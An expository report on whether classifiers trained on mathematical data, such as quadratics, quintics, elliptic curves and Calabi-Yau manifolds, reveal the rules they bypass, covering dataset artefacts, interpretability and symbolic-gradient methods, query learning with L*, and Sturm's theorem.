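# Can a classifier trained on mathematical data reveal the rule it bypasses?

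## What it means for a classifier to bypass a mathematical rule

A classifier is a function, learned from labelled examples, that assigns each input to one of several classes. A spam filter is a familiar example. Since about 2017, mathematicians and physicists have trained classifiers on mathematical objects such as integers, polynomials, knots and curves to predict properties that normally have to be calculated. Many of these classifiers are right more than 95% of the time, apparently without performing the calculation that defines the property.

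For a classifier to bypass the rule, its input must carry enough information about the answer to make the calculation unnecessary, at least most of the time. That information may be a fact about the mathematical objects or an accident of how somebody collected the examples. If it is a fact about the objects, mathematicians would like to have it as an explicit rule, meaning a formula, algorithm or criterion that a person can state without the trained model and then check or prove on its own.

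### Fitting a function to computed examples

A small test case from school algebra is deciding whether the quadratic ax² + bx + c, with a not zero, has real roots. The explicit rule is that the roots are real exactly when the discriminant, b² − 4ac, is zero or positive. To turn this into a learning problem, a researcher draws thousands of triples (a, b, c) at random and uses the discriminant to label each one "real" or "not real". The classifier receives only the triples and their labels, not the discriminants.

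The usual classifier is a neural network, a large function composed of many simple ones, with adjustable numbers called parameters. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026) describes how these parameters are fitted. A loss adds up the errors over all examples, for instance the squared differences between the network's outputs and the labels. Training computes the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Nothing in this procedure refers to a discriminant, and any parameters that give a low loss are acceptable.

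A network could get a low loss by memorising its training examples, so researchers hold some examples back and count the errors on those. Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub (2026), in *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification*, ran this test on quadratics. Their networks reached 99.3% accuracy from the raw coefficients and 100% when given the ratio b²/ac. A decision tree, which is a nested series of if-then tests, also reached 100% with the ratio. The tree placed a cut close to 4.0, which matches the theory because the condition for real roots, b² ≥ 4ac, becomes b²/ac ≥ 4 when ac is positive. (When ac is negative the roots are always real, so the complete rule needs another cut at zero.) The tree's rule can be read from its tests, but the network with 99.3% accuracy may contain either something like b² − 4ac or a patchwork of local approximations close to the true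 boundary, and its accuracy is consistent with either.

### What is unusual about mathematical data

The label on a quadratic follows from a definition, so it avoids the mistakes people make when they label photographs of cats. Yang-Hui He (2025), in *Mathematics*, stresses that such data carry no statistical error, and *A Triumvirate of AI Driven Theoretical Discovery* (2024), by the same author, adds that they are easy to obtain because a computer can always produce more. Producing them can still take a lot of computation, as with one catalogue of 921,497 geometric shapes that took 7,487 hours of processor time. Because a definition determines each label, mathematicians can do two things that researchers working with photographs cannot. They can test a classifier on objects far from its training examples and still know the right answers, and they can try to prove a proposed rule for every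 case at once.

A mathematical dataset is usually a finite sample from an infinite population of objects, as Douglas and Lee (2025) point out in *Mathematical Data Science*. Tables of knots, for example, commonly stop at some maximum number of crossings. Douglas and Lee propose defining the dataset with mathematical precision as a set of objects, a function that computes chosen invariants of each object, and a stated way of picking finite subsets. An invariant is a quantity that stays the same under every allowed change of an object's description. For example, doubling the coefficients a, b and c of a quadratic equation changes its description but not its roots. The discriminant becomes four times as large, but its sign stays the same, so the sign is an invariant.

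### The first experiments, in 2017

The question took its present form in string theory, a branch of physics that posits extra dimensions curled up into shapes known as Calabi-Yau manifolds. Computing the properties of these shapes often requires a Gröbner basis, a standard form for a system of polynomial equations, and the time this takes can grow doubly exponentially. In *Deep-Learning the Landscape*, Yang-Hui He (2017) tried to predict one such property with a neural network instead. The network received each of 7,890 manifolds as a 12-by-15 grid of small integers and had to predict one of its Hodge numbers, a whole number between 0 and 19 that describes the geometry. After about six minutes of training on 4,000 of the manifolds, the network made 184 errors on the full list, an accuracy of 97.7%. That list includes the 4,000 training examples, so the figure somewhat overstates the network's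 accuracy on new manifolds. Even if every error fell among the 3,890 unseen manifolds, the accuracy there would be 95.3%.

Krefl and Seong (2017), in *Machine Learning of Calabi-Yau Volumes*, separated their training and test data more carefully. They predicted the minimum volume of a related family of shapes, which physicists normally find by minimising a function. Each shape corresponds to a polygon drawn on a grid, and different polygons can describe the same shape. Krefl and Seong began with 187,389 polygons and removed the equivalent ones, which left 15,151, so that no shape could appear in both the training and test data. A quadratic formula in three simple counts of grid points and corners came within 2.2% of the right volume on average. A network that also received the polygon itself came within 1%. Carifio, Halverson and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning in the String Landscape*,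 used a simple classifier to arrive at a conjecture about when a particular symmetry group, E6, arises in a large family of string models, and then proved it.

Prediction did not always work. When Yang-Hui He asked a network for the nth prime number given n, it got 5 of the first 5,000 right. Pozdnyakov (2026) has since proved a limit for a related problem in *On (not) learning the Möbius function*. The Möbius function of n is 0 if the square of a prime divides n, and otherwise +1 or −1 according to whether n has an even or odd number of prime factors. The result applies to a fully connected network that receives n as its remainders on division by many primes, or as its digits in a prime base, and trains by noisy gradient descent for a reasonable number of steps. As the inputs get longer, the probability that the network does noticeably better than always answering 0 approaches zero, even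 with unlimited exact labels. The theorem does not cover other encodings of n or other training methods.

### Four things an accurate classifier may be doing

A network might compute the rule itself. The identity 4ac = (a + c)² − (a − c)² turns the discriminant into b² + (a − c)² − (a + c)², so a network would need only three units that each square a simple sum, followed by an addition and a check of the sign. Ordinary networks have no squaring units, but they can approximate them. Halverson recalls the theorem that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, but notes that the theorem does not establish whether training will find the right parameters.

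Or the classifier might use a known shortcut, a quantity that is easier to compute and that an existing theorem or accepted heuristic ties to the label. For a quadratic ax² + bx + c, if a and c have opposite signs, the discriminant b² − 4ac is positive and the roots must be real. When the coefficients are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, a classifier that answers "real" exactly when those signs differ is right 87.3% of the time without doing any arithmetic. *Studying number theory with deep learning* (Lowry-Duda, 2025) describes a better shortcut for a harder problem, deciding whether an integer is squarefree, meaning that no square larger than 1 divides it. The obvious method is to factor the integer, but a network that only checks for divisibility by 4, 9, 25 and a few more small squares will be right about 96.7% of the time, against 60.8% for always answering "squarefree". Following the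 mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, Lowry-Duda expects that more training would bring "nearly 100% accuracy and nearly 0% understanding". Mathematicians who discussed these models kept looking for ways to compute the function, although the models only had to predict it.

A new regularity is a pattern in the objects that nobody had stated before and that holds beyond the dataset. Quadratics are too well understood to provide an example, so this one comes from elliptic curves, which have equations such as y² = x³ + x + 1. The rank of an elliptic curve measures how plentiful its rational points are. For each prime p, a number called a_p records how many solutions the equation has modulo p. Douglas and Lee recount how a simple classifier used these numbers to tell rank 0 from rank 1 with nearly 99% accuracy. To see why the data separated so well, the researchers averaged a_p over many curves of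 equal rank and found that the averages oscillate as p grows, which nobody had expected. They named the oscillations murmurations, after the flocking of starlings, and number theorists have since proved them in related settings. *Murmurations* (2026) credits the discovery to both human choices about how to represent the curves and machine learning's sensitivity to faint patterns in large amounts of data. Yang-Hui He counts it among the few results that come close to passing the Birch test, a proposed standard for AI-guided discovery.

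The fourth possibility is a dataset artefact, a cue that predicts the label only because of how somebody chose or encoded the examples. Suppose a researcher generates quadratics with real roots by choosing two roots r and s and expanding (x − r)(x − s), and generates the others by drawing random coefficients until the discriminant is negative. Every quadratic in the first group has a = 1, so a classifier that uses only a will score almost perfectly, even on held-out examples.

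Real datasets can allow subtler ways to bypass a rule. *Lessons on Datasets and Paradigms in Machine Learning for Symbolic Computation* (del Río and England, 2024) studies classifiers that choose the order in which an algebra program handles a problem's variables, which can change the running time enormously. In the standard collection of problems, some orders were the best choice far more often than others. Variable names are arbitrary, so a preference for one order by name has no mathematical content. Renaming the variables changes the correct label in a predictable way, so the collection could be balanced and then enlarged by renaming. These steps improved the classifiers' results by 28% and 38% on average, respectively.

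Whether a classifier is using a known shortcut or a new regularity depends on what is already in the mathematical literature, since the network may do the same thing in either case. A single classifier can also combine several of the four, for example by relying on a theorem for most inputs and an artefact for the rest.

### Why accuracy cannot tell them apart

A classifier can score better than 50% on plain accuracy without using its input. With coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, about 62.7% of quadratics have real roots, so a function that always answers "real" is right 62.7% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracies on each class, which gives this function 50%. For classifiers that output a score, another measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is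 perfect. In *Machine Learning meets Algebraic Combinatorics*, Chau, Jenne and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict a property of permutations called mHeight. For permutations of ten elements the networks scored 99.9%, but always guessing the most common value scored 94.2%. The paper leaves open whether the networks approximate mHeight or exploit other correlations.

However the score is refined, a test on examples from the same source as the training data cannot show which rule a classifier uses, because every function that gives the right answers on those examples scores equally well. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. A network trained on them did very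 well on new pictures of the same kind but did no better than guessing when the shapes were moved, because it had classified by position. Classifying by shape, position or the number of white pixels would have passed the first test. Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut learning" to mean adopting a decision rule that does well on test data like the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. Their "shortcut" is therefore what this report calls a dataset artefact, whereas a known shortcut, such as the sign test for quadratics, rests on a theorem and still works when the data change.

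Training may even favour the wrong feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a network trained on data whose true label is the exclusive-or of two inputs, meaning that exactly one of them holds. If the data also contain a feature that correlates with the label in a simpler, linear way, the network can no longer learn the exclusive-or from a number of examples that would otherwise be enough.

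*UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, defines an artefact as an attribute that shifts the probability of a label, so that P(Y = y | A = a) differs from P(Y = y). This definition is too broad for mathematics because it also covers the sign of the discriminant, which is a legitimate basis for a label. An artefact can be recognised by sampling the examples differently and seeing its association with the label disappear. *UNMASK* also allows for a model that relies on only some of the artefacts present, so searching the data beforehand and finding a cue does not show that the classifier uses it.

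New data can expose an artefact, but a theorem-backed shortcut, a new regularity and the rule itself will all survive the change of data. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) concludes that high accuracy indicates a stable association in the observed data, and that only a proof makes it a theorem. Without a proof, one can look for inputs on which the candidate explanations disagree. For example, the quadratic x² + 3x + 1 has real roots, but the sign test misclassifies it. This method requires already having the candidates, and there are theoretical limits on how much of a rule anyone can recover from a classifier's decision boundary alone.

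### Tools for finding candidates

Interpretability research offers several ways to extract a candidate rule from a trained model. Attribution, or saliency, scores how strongly each input feature influences the output. For the quadratic, it would show that a, b and c all matter but would not give the formula. A surrogate model is a simpler model, such as a decision tree, that researchers fit to imitate a complex one, a process also called distillation. Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub train a tree on the network's predictions instead of the true labels, then measure its fidelity, the share of unseen inputs on which the tree and network agree. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits given data. In Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub's experiments, it recovered the discriminant rule from raw coefficients in two of five trials.

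These methods usually work from inputs and outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead try to work out the algorithm a network carries out from its weights and internal activity. A probe is a simple model trained to read a chosen quantity from that activity, such as a linear function that recovers b² − 4ac from a middle layer. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that point, but the rest of the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can use ablation, which means removing part of the internal activity to see whether the output changes. They can also use activation patching, which means replacing that part with activity from another input. For example, they record the network's activity on x² + 3x + 1, which has real roots, and insert a piece of the recording while the network processes x² + x + 1, which has none. If the answer changes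 to "real", that piece affects the decision.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes how a model computes its outputs, not just the outputs themselves. If a network classifies quadratics by adding and subtracting three squares, a decision tree with cuts at 0 and 4 would be an unfaithful explanation of it, even if the two agreed on every quadratic in the test set.

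## What theory says about recovering a rule from a fitted function

A classifier learns from finitely many examples and outputs only labels, and both facts limit what anyone can recover from it. Assumptions about the form of the rule or better access to the model can supply some of the missing information, but a mathematical problem may not satisfy those assumptions.

### Finite data fit infinitely many rules

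Suppose a researcher has labelled a thousand quadratics according to whether they have real roots. The true rule is D ≥ 0, where D is the discriminant, b² − 4ac. Let P be the product of the squared distances from (a, b, c) to the thousand training triples, so that P is zero on the training examples and positive everywhere else. For every positive number K, the rule D + KP ≥ 0 also labels all thousand examples correctly, but it misclassifies some other quadratics as having real roots. If K is huge, it misclassifies nearly all quadratics without real roots. Labelling another thousand quadratics changes P, but infinitely many wrong rules still fit the data.

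*Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) states the same limit for formal languages, which are sets of strings: finitely many yes-or-no labels generally do not identify one. Using a neural network does not remove the problem. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, points out that some ReLU network reproduces any finite list of rational data points exactly, provided no input appears twice. (A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.)

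A reason to prefer D ≥ 0 must therefore come from outside the data. The usual reason is simplicity, measured for example by the number of symbols in a formula, which depends on the symbols available. The condition "no square larger than 1 divides n" is short if divisibility is a basic operation, but awkward to express using only arithmetic and exponentials.

With a stronger assumption, finite data can be enough to identify the rule. If the rule is known to have the form pb² + qac ≥ 0, with p and q whole numbers between −10 and 10, there are only 441 candidates, and a modest number of suitable examples will eliminate all but b² − 4ac and its positive multiples. This guarantee fails if the true rule is not among the candidates, and nobody knows whether it is when the problem is unsolved. The chosen inputs may not even determine the answer. For instance, classifiers can reach near-perfect accuracy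 from incomplete knot invariants, even though different knots can share the same values.

### A classifier fixes only a boundary

The decision boundary of a classifier is the surface where its label changes. For quadratics this is b² = 4ac. Any function that is positive on one side of it and negative on the other gives the same labels as the discriminant D = b² − 4ac. Examples are D + D³ and D multiplied by e^a. The ratio b²/(ac), with a threshold of 4, also gives the same labels when ac is positive.

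The gradient of a function lists its slopes with respect to each input and points in the direction of fastest increase. For the discriminant and the ratio, the gradients with respect to (a, b, c) are:

- b² − 4ac: (−4c, 2b, −4a)
- b²/(ac): (−b²/(a²c), 2b/(ac), −b²/(ac²))

At (1, 2, 1), which is the quadratic x² + 2x + 1 with its double root, the discriminant and the ratio both have gradient (−4, 4, −4). At (1, 3, 1), away from the boundary, the discriminant has gradient (−4, 6, −4) and the ratio has (−9, 6, −9), which points in a different direction. The two gradients are parallel at every boundary point where ac is positive, because substituting b² = 4ac into the ratio's gradient gives the discriminant's gradient divided by ac. A researcher therefore cannot determine from the boundary alone which of the two formulas a network has learned.

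The choice matters to a mathematician because the formulas extend differently to other cases. The discriminant works with one threshold in every case. The ratio needs its second threshold, at 0, to cover negative ac, but it still fails when b = 0, since x² + 1 and x² − 1 both have ratio 0 and only x² − 1 has real roots. Random decimal coefficients almost never produce b = 0, but integer coefficients often do.

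### Searching for a formula with matching gradients

Before giving a label, a trained network usually computes an unrestricted score, which a sigmoid function squashes into a number between 0 and 1. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, removes the sigmoid and looks for a formula behind the score.

A rule can be hard to recover because a network may compute a simple quantity g and then distort it, so that its score is f = φ(g) for some complicated but invertible function φ. Since φ is invertible, f and g have the same level sets, which are the sets of inputs on which a function is constant. Wetzel treats all functions that share level sets as one concept. By the chain rule, the gradient of f is φ′(g) times the gradient of g, so φ can change the gradient's length but not the line it points along. Dividing every gradient by its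 length removes φ, even if φ is unknown. Under Wetzel's definition, D and D + D³ are one concept, but D and b²/(ac) are different concepts, because their gradients at (1, 3, 1) point along different lines.

Wetzel tested the method on seven artificial problems, each with 10,000 points and between two and six variables. The network had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. After training, Wetzel computed its normalised gradients, leaving out inputs on which it was almost certain of the label, because the sigmoid is nearly flat there and gives training little to work with. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate formulas, then searched for one whose normalised gradients matched. It could use addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, sines and exponentials, in formulas of up to 30 symbols. The result was a list of formulas of increasing complexity and accuracy.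 In six of the problems a single formula defined the classes:

| True rule | Closest formula found |
|---|---|
| x₁² + 2x₂² > 1 | x₁² + 2x₂² |
| x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + 2x₂² > 5 | x₁² + 2.81x₁x₂ + 1.97x₂², after squaring |
| x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) > 1 | x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) |
| exp(x₁ − x₂) − πx₃ > 1 | exp(x₁ − x₂) − 3.125x₃, after squaring |
| x₁ exp(−½(x₂² + x₃²)) > 1/5 | x₁ exp(−0.479(x₂² + x₃²)) |
| x₁x₂ / ((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²) > 1 | x₁x₂ − ((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²) |

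The thresholds are missing because the gradient of a constant is zero, so a researcher has to fit them afterwards. Wetzel counts four of the results as exact in form and two as good approximations. The tabulated formula for x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + 2x₂² is weaker than it looks, because the search returned a linear expression, −0.712x₁ + x₂, whose level sets are parallel lines, while those of the true function are hyperbolas. The linear expression also gives the tabulated formula only if its minus sign is a misprint.

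In the last problem, the search returned a difference where the true rule has a ratio. The two formulas give identical labels, because a ratio of positive numbers exceeds 1 exactly when their difference exceeds 0, as b² − 4ac and b²/(ac) do when ac is positive. Wetzel regards the result as a failure to learn the division and suggests that the search found an approximation, but the network itself may have learned the difference, in which case the method described it correctly.

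Wetzel also ran a symbolic search directly on the labels, without a network, and it recovered three of the six rules. The seventh problem was designed to have more than one answer. In one class the products x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ were both above 1, and in the other both were below 1, so either product was enough to classify every point. The direct search returned x₁x₂. The gradient method returned x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, which correlated strongly with the network's score, while neither product alone did. A formula can therefore classify every point correctly without describing what the network computes. Researchers have also given conflicting explanations of one trained model even when they could inspect its internals.

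Patel and Wetzel (2025), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, applied the method to single units inside networks trained to recognise when two inputs are related. One network, for example, had to decide whether two matrices differed only by a change of basis, which preserves trace and determinant. The method recovered all twelve invariants they looked for, including trace, determinant, energy and angular momentum. For a mass on a spring with energy ½v² + ½x², it returned v² + x², which has the same level sets.

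Patel and Wetzel already knew the answers, which helped in several ways. From each list of candidates, they picked the formula closest to the correct one. They report that this formula often sits where the error falls most steeply. Someone could use that criterion on an unsolved problem, but it isn't reliable. Some networks learned a polynomial approximation until Patel and Wetzel widened the range of the data. Networks also tended to learn the trace, and they obtained the determinant only by giving all the matrices in each training comparison the same trace.

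Wetzel's argument that matching gradients imply a shared concept assumes smooth functions on a closed, bounded region without holes, but these conditions are not quite sufficient. Between −1 and 1, let f equal x² for negative x and 2x² for positive x. Its normalised gradient matches that of x² everywhere, yet f is 1 at −1 and 2 at 1, while x² is 1 at both points, so no function φ turns one into the other. The argument holds only if each level set is in one piece. The discriminant fails this condition because the quadratics with D = −3 split into those with a and c both positive and those with both negative.

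Discrete data break the assumptions more severely, because nothing lies between one permutation or knot and the next. A network that receives permutations or knots as numbers still has gradients, but these partly reflect how it interpolates between them, where no labels constrain it.

### Choosing the questions

Random examples are the weakest form of access to a function. Anyone with a trained classifier can also choose an input and see the answer, or read the weights. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) compares these kinds of access by how much data and computation distillation takes with each.

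One of the simplest cases is a k-junta, a function of d binary inputs whose value depends on only k of them. Computer scientists conjecture that finding a k-junta from noisy random examples takes on the order of d^k operations, or 10²⁰ when d is 100 and k is 10. The problem is much easier if one can choose inputs and query the network for its outputs. A search can start with two inputs that get different outputs, change half of the positions in which they differ, and keep whichever half contains the change in output. With 100 positions, seven such steps isolate one that matters. For a fixed chance of failure, the full procedure needs on the order of k log d + 2^k queries, or about a thousand in this example. The procedure requires a network that computes the junta exactly and a rule that ignores most of its inputs, but trained networks usually make some errors, and many mathematical rules,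 like the discriminant, use every input.

Queries can also recover rules for inputs of unlimited length. A finite automaton has finitely many states, reads a string one letter at a time, and accepts or rejects it according to the state it ends in. The strings it accepts form its language. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced L*, an algorithm that identifies such a language exactly from two types of question. A membership query asks whether one string is in the language. An equivalence query proposes a complete automaton, and Angluin defines the answer as either yes or a counterexample, which is a string the automaton wrongly accepts or rejects.

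*A Categorical Framework for Learning Generalised Tree Automata* (2020) uses a simple example language that contains every string of the letter a except the string of length 1.

These are the whole numbers other than 1, written as tally marks. The run in *A Categorical Framework for Learning Generalised Tree Automata* starts with only the empty string. The steps below follow the version of L* in the University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*.

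The learner queries the empty string, which is in the language, and a, which is not, so these need different states. It then queries aa, which is in the language, and provisionally gives it the same state as the empty string. The resulting two-state automaton accepts the strings of even length. This agrees with all three answers but is wrong, and an equivalence query returns a counterexample such as aaa.

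Tracing aaa through the automaton locates the mistake. If aa and the empty string really shared a state, adding one more a to each would give the same answer, but aaa is in the language and a is not. So aa gets its own state, and the learner from now on also tests every string with one more a added:

| String read so far | In the language? | In the language with one more a? |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no |
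| a | no | yes |
| aa | yes | yes |
| aaa | yes | yes |

The rows for aa and aaa match, so aaa needs no new state. The new automaton starts in the state for the empty string, moves to the state for a, then to the state for aa, and stays there. It rejects only in the state for a. A second equivalence query confirms that the automaton is correct.

For a language whose smallest automaton has m states, L* needs at most m equivalence queries. The number of membership queries it needs grows polynomially with m and logarithmically with the length of the longest counterexample. Learning efficiently requires both types of query. Angluin (1990) proved in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* that no polynomial-time algorithm can identify finite automata from equivalence queries alone. Membership queries alone are not enough either, since an automaton might accept only a single password of n binary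 digits, and finding it could take 2ⁿ guesses.

In mathematics, a computer answers membership queries by calculating the label. An equivalence query is much harder to answer, because it requires either a proof that the proposed rule holds for every object or a counterexample. L* also works only if a finite automaton can express the rule. For example, no finite automaton recognises the prime numbers from their decimal digits, so L* would keep adding states for ever.

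Researchers can approximate the equivalence query when a trained network takes the place of the mathematical property. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) does this for recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and update a list of numbers as they go. The method divides the possible lists into a few regions and treats each region as a state, which gives a rough second automaton to compare with the one from L*. When the two automata disagree on a string, running the network on that string shows which is wrong. If the L* automaton is wrong, L* receives the string as a counterexample; if the rough automaton is wrong, the method divides a region further. Every counterexample is genuine, but agreement between the two automata does not prove that either matches the network. The method found networks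 that had 100% accuracy on training and test data but had not learned the intended language, and it produced strings that they misclassified.

### Reading the weights

Access to a network's internals can help where queries do not. Boix-Adserà considers a network that has implicitly learned a small decision tree over binary inputs. Extracting the tree from queries alone is NP-hard in general, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. Boix-Adserà gives a polynomial-time method for uniformly random inputs when the network satisfies the linear representation property. Each path down the tree from its root corresponds to a statement such as "x₃ is true and x₇ is false", and the property requires each such statement to be a linear function of the network's internal activity. The algorithm uses linear probes to test which statements the network represents, then builds the tree from those.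 For other input distributions, the running time can grow exponentially with the tree's depth.

Boix-Adserà extracted trees from networks trained on decision trees, so the condition can hold in practice. But a mathematical rule need not be a small tree. A tree that splits on a, b and c separately can only approximate the curved surface b² = 4ac with a staircase, and a closer approximation needs more steps.

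### Parity, a short rule that training misses

None of these methods can extract a rule that the network never learned. Gradient training has much more trouble than L* learning the parity language, which consists of the binary strings with an odd number of ones. L* finds the language's two-state automaton after asking about five strings: the empty string, 0, 1, 10 and 11.

In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on strings of length 32 and tested them on strings of length 100. The training labels were the target automaton's states, which for most languages are more informative than a yes or no. On six languages other than parity, an extension of L* recovered the exact target automaton from 17 of 18 trained networks. On parity, the networks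 scored 45.8% over the last ten positions of the test strings, no better than guessing, and made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average. Adriaensen and Maene cite a proof that transformers of this type can express parity, so the architecture is not the obstacle.

A simple calculation suggests that training is difficult because partial progress does not reduce the loss. If a network has correctly combined all but one digit of a random string, its answer is still right only half the time, because the missing digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The loss therefore has little slope to guide training. For parity on an unknown set of k positions, which is a k-junta, a related theorem shows that the barrier of about d^k operations holds for algorithms that use only statistical averages over the examples.

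The difficulty depends on the method and the encoding. Each exact example of parity on an unknown set of positions gives a linear equation modulo 2, and slightly more than d random examples are usually enough to solve for the set by elimination. Computed mathematical labels have no noise, so this method would work on them, but only for someone who already suspected a parity rule. The encoding matters because a network that received the number of ones as an extra input would only have to tell odd from even. Parity rules occur in number theory, for example in the Möbius function on squarefree integers.

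### Checking an extracted rule against the network

Once a method has produced a rule, someone has to check whether the network obeys it on all inputs, not just a sample. Wurm analysed how hard this is for rules of the form "if the input satisfies this condition, the output satisfies that one". A condition may combine intervals, such as 2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 5, or linear inequalities, such as x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 3, and may also require that at least a given number of these hold.

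For ReLU networks, Wurm proved that checking such rules is co-NP-complete. If a rule is false, a short certificate can show the violation by recording which units are active and which inequalities hold, and verifying it only requires solving a system of linear inequalities. But unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always decide whether a violation exists. The proof turns a logical formula into a network whose output reaches 1 somewhere on the unit cube exactly when some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula. The rule "the output stays below 1" then holds exactly when no choice satisfies it, so a fast rule checker would also solve a standard NP-complete problem. Checking is also co-NP-complete for Boolean networks, whose units output only 0 or 1.

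These are worst-case results, and a small mathematical problem may be much easier. A layer of 100 ReLU units has 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable patterns of active and inactive units. But with three inputs, a, b and c, each unit switches between active and inactive across a plane. The 100 planes divide space into at most 166,751 regions, which a computer could check one by one.

Wurm also proved that a finite set of these rules cannot fully determine the numerical output of a ReLU network unless that output is constant. A non-constant output has a slope in some region, so a slightly altered network can satisfy all the same rules. This result is less of an obstacle for classifiers because it concerns the score, not the label. A ReLU network's labels divide its inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions, which a finite list of linear rules can describe, although the list may be too long to be useful.

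The discriminant falls outside this framework because b² ≥ 4ac is not a linear condition. No ReLU network can match it exactly, because the network's boundary consists of flat pieces and the surface b² = 4ac is curved. An exact check would therefore reject the correct rule for every such network. A more useful test would measure how often and where the network and the rule give different answers. A proof can settle whether the rule is true of quadratics without using the network. Multiplying ax² + bx + c = 0 by 4a and rearranging gives (2ax + b)² = b² − 4ac, which has a real solution exactly when the right-hand side is not negative.

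## Known rules, judged from the classifier's answers alone

An extracted rule is easiest to judge when the right one is already known. Several studies have therefore trained models on properties that mathematicians can already calculate, then tried to work out what the models had learned from their answers alone. A study of quintic polynomials used standard extraction tools and got a wrong rule. Three studies of integers got further, mostly by looking closely at the models' mistakes.

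### Counting the real roots of a quintic

In their main experiment, Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub trained classifiers to predict the number of real roots of a quintic, x⁵ + px⁴ + qx³ + rx² + sx + t, from its coefficients. They drew 40,000 quintics with coefficients between −10 and 10 and computed the roots numerically. Non-real roots come in pairs, so a quintic without repeated roots has one, three or five real roots.

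Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 33%. Over 20 repetitions, neural networks averaged 84.3% and decision trees 59.9%. In a smaller preliminary comparison, methods that combine many trees scored about 63%, and logistic regression, which can only draw flat boundaries, scored 41.6%.

Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub then supplied extra features from the theory of polynomials. The most useful, which they call Crit8, is the number of sign changes in the polynomial's values at its critical points (where the slope of the graph is zero), taken from left to right. With Crit8 added to the coefficients, the trees rose to 84.2% and the networks to 89.9%.

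They also ran symbolic regression on the coefficients of polynomials of each degree. It did much worse above degree 3:

| Degree | Terms in the discriminant | Network accuracy | Symbolic regression accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 99.3% | 97.3% |
| 3 | 5 | 98.5% | 94.4% |
| 4 | 16 | 97.5% | 47.3% |
| 5 | 59 | 84.3% | 53.5% |

The search found an accurate but complicated formula for cubics and a simple linear one for quartics. The length of the true rule is one plausible reason for the drop, since a search that builds formulas piece by piece on a fixed budget is unlikely to find 16 particular terms, let alone 59. Also, above degree 3, the discriminant alone does not determine the number of real roots. Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub acknowledge that a longer search might do better.

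### Quintics do have an exact rule

Quintics appealed to Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub partly because of the Abel-Ruffini theorem, which proves that no general formula built from arithmetic and radicals gives their roots. They infer that quintics, unlike polynomials of lower degree, lack "a clean algebraic decision boundary". But the theorem is about finding roots, and counting the real ones is easier. Sturm's theorem, from 1829, which they also mention, gives an exact method for doing so.

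The method starts with the polynomial and its derivative. It divides the first by the second, keeps the remainder with its sign reversed, and repeats with the last two polynomials until the division leaves no remainder. It then counts the sign changes along the resulting list of polynomials, once for very large negative x and once for very large positive x. The difference between the two counts is the number of distinct real roots.

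For x² + bx + c, the list is x² + bx + c, 2x + b and (b² − 4c)/4, so the last entry is a quarter of the discriminant. If the discriminant is positive, the signs are +, −, + on the far left and +, +, + on the far right. The number of sign changes drops from two to zero, so there are two real roots. If the discriminant is negative, there is one sign change on each side, so there are no real roots.

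Gonzalez and Weinberg (2019), in *Real Univariate Quintics*, carried out the same divisions for a quintic with letters as coefficients. The number of real roots depends on the signs of four expressions: the discriminant D and three others, L1, L2 and L3. The shortest is L3 = 2p² − 5q. It equals half the sum of the squared differences between the roots, so it must be positive if all five are real and distinct. When D is not zero, the rule is:

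- If D is negative, there are three real roots.
- If D, L1, L2 and L3 are all positive, there are five.
- If D is positive and the other three are not all positive, there is one.

For x⁵ − 5x³ + 7x, the values are D = 49,392, L1 = −840, L2 = 100 and L3 = 25, so there should be one real root. The polynomial factors as x(x⁴ − 5x² + 7), and the second factor is never zero for real x, which confirms that 0 is the only real root. Yang, Hou and Zeng, in *Complete Discrimination System for Polynomials*, had earlier proposed a general algorithm for producing such conditions, which nobody had given before for degrees above 4.

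So an exact rule for quintics exists, although it is long. The decision trees could have expressed it, because Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub tried adding sign counts from Sturm's method as features. A quintic's Sturm list normally has six members, and the count on the far left is then 5, 4 or 3 for five, three or one real roots. Two cuts on that count should classify almost every quintic correctly, yet the trees with Sturm features scored only 62.1%. This suggests a fault in how the features were computed or used, rather than a limit on what trees can express.

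### The distilled tree and its mistakes

Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub trained a network on all 63 of their features and, to find out what it had learned, distilled it into a surrogate tree with 98.9% fidelity. The tree's balanced accuracy was 84.6%, against 87.0% for the network, and Crit8 accounted for 97.5% of the tree's feature importance. The tree predicted one real root when there were no sign changes, three when there was one change, and five when there were two or more.

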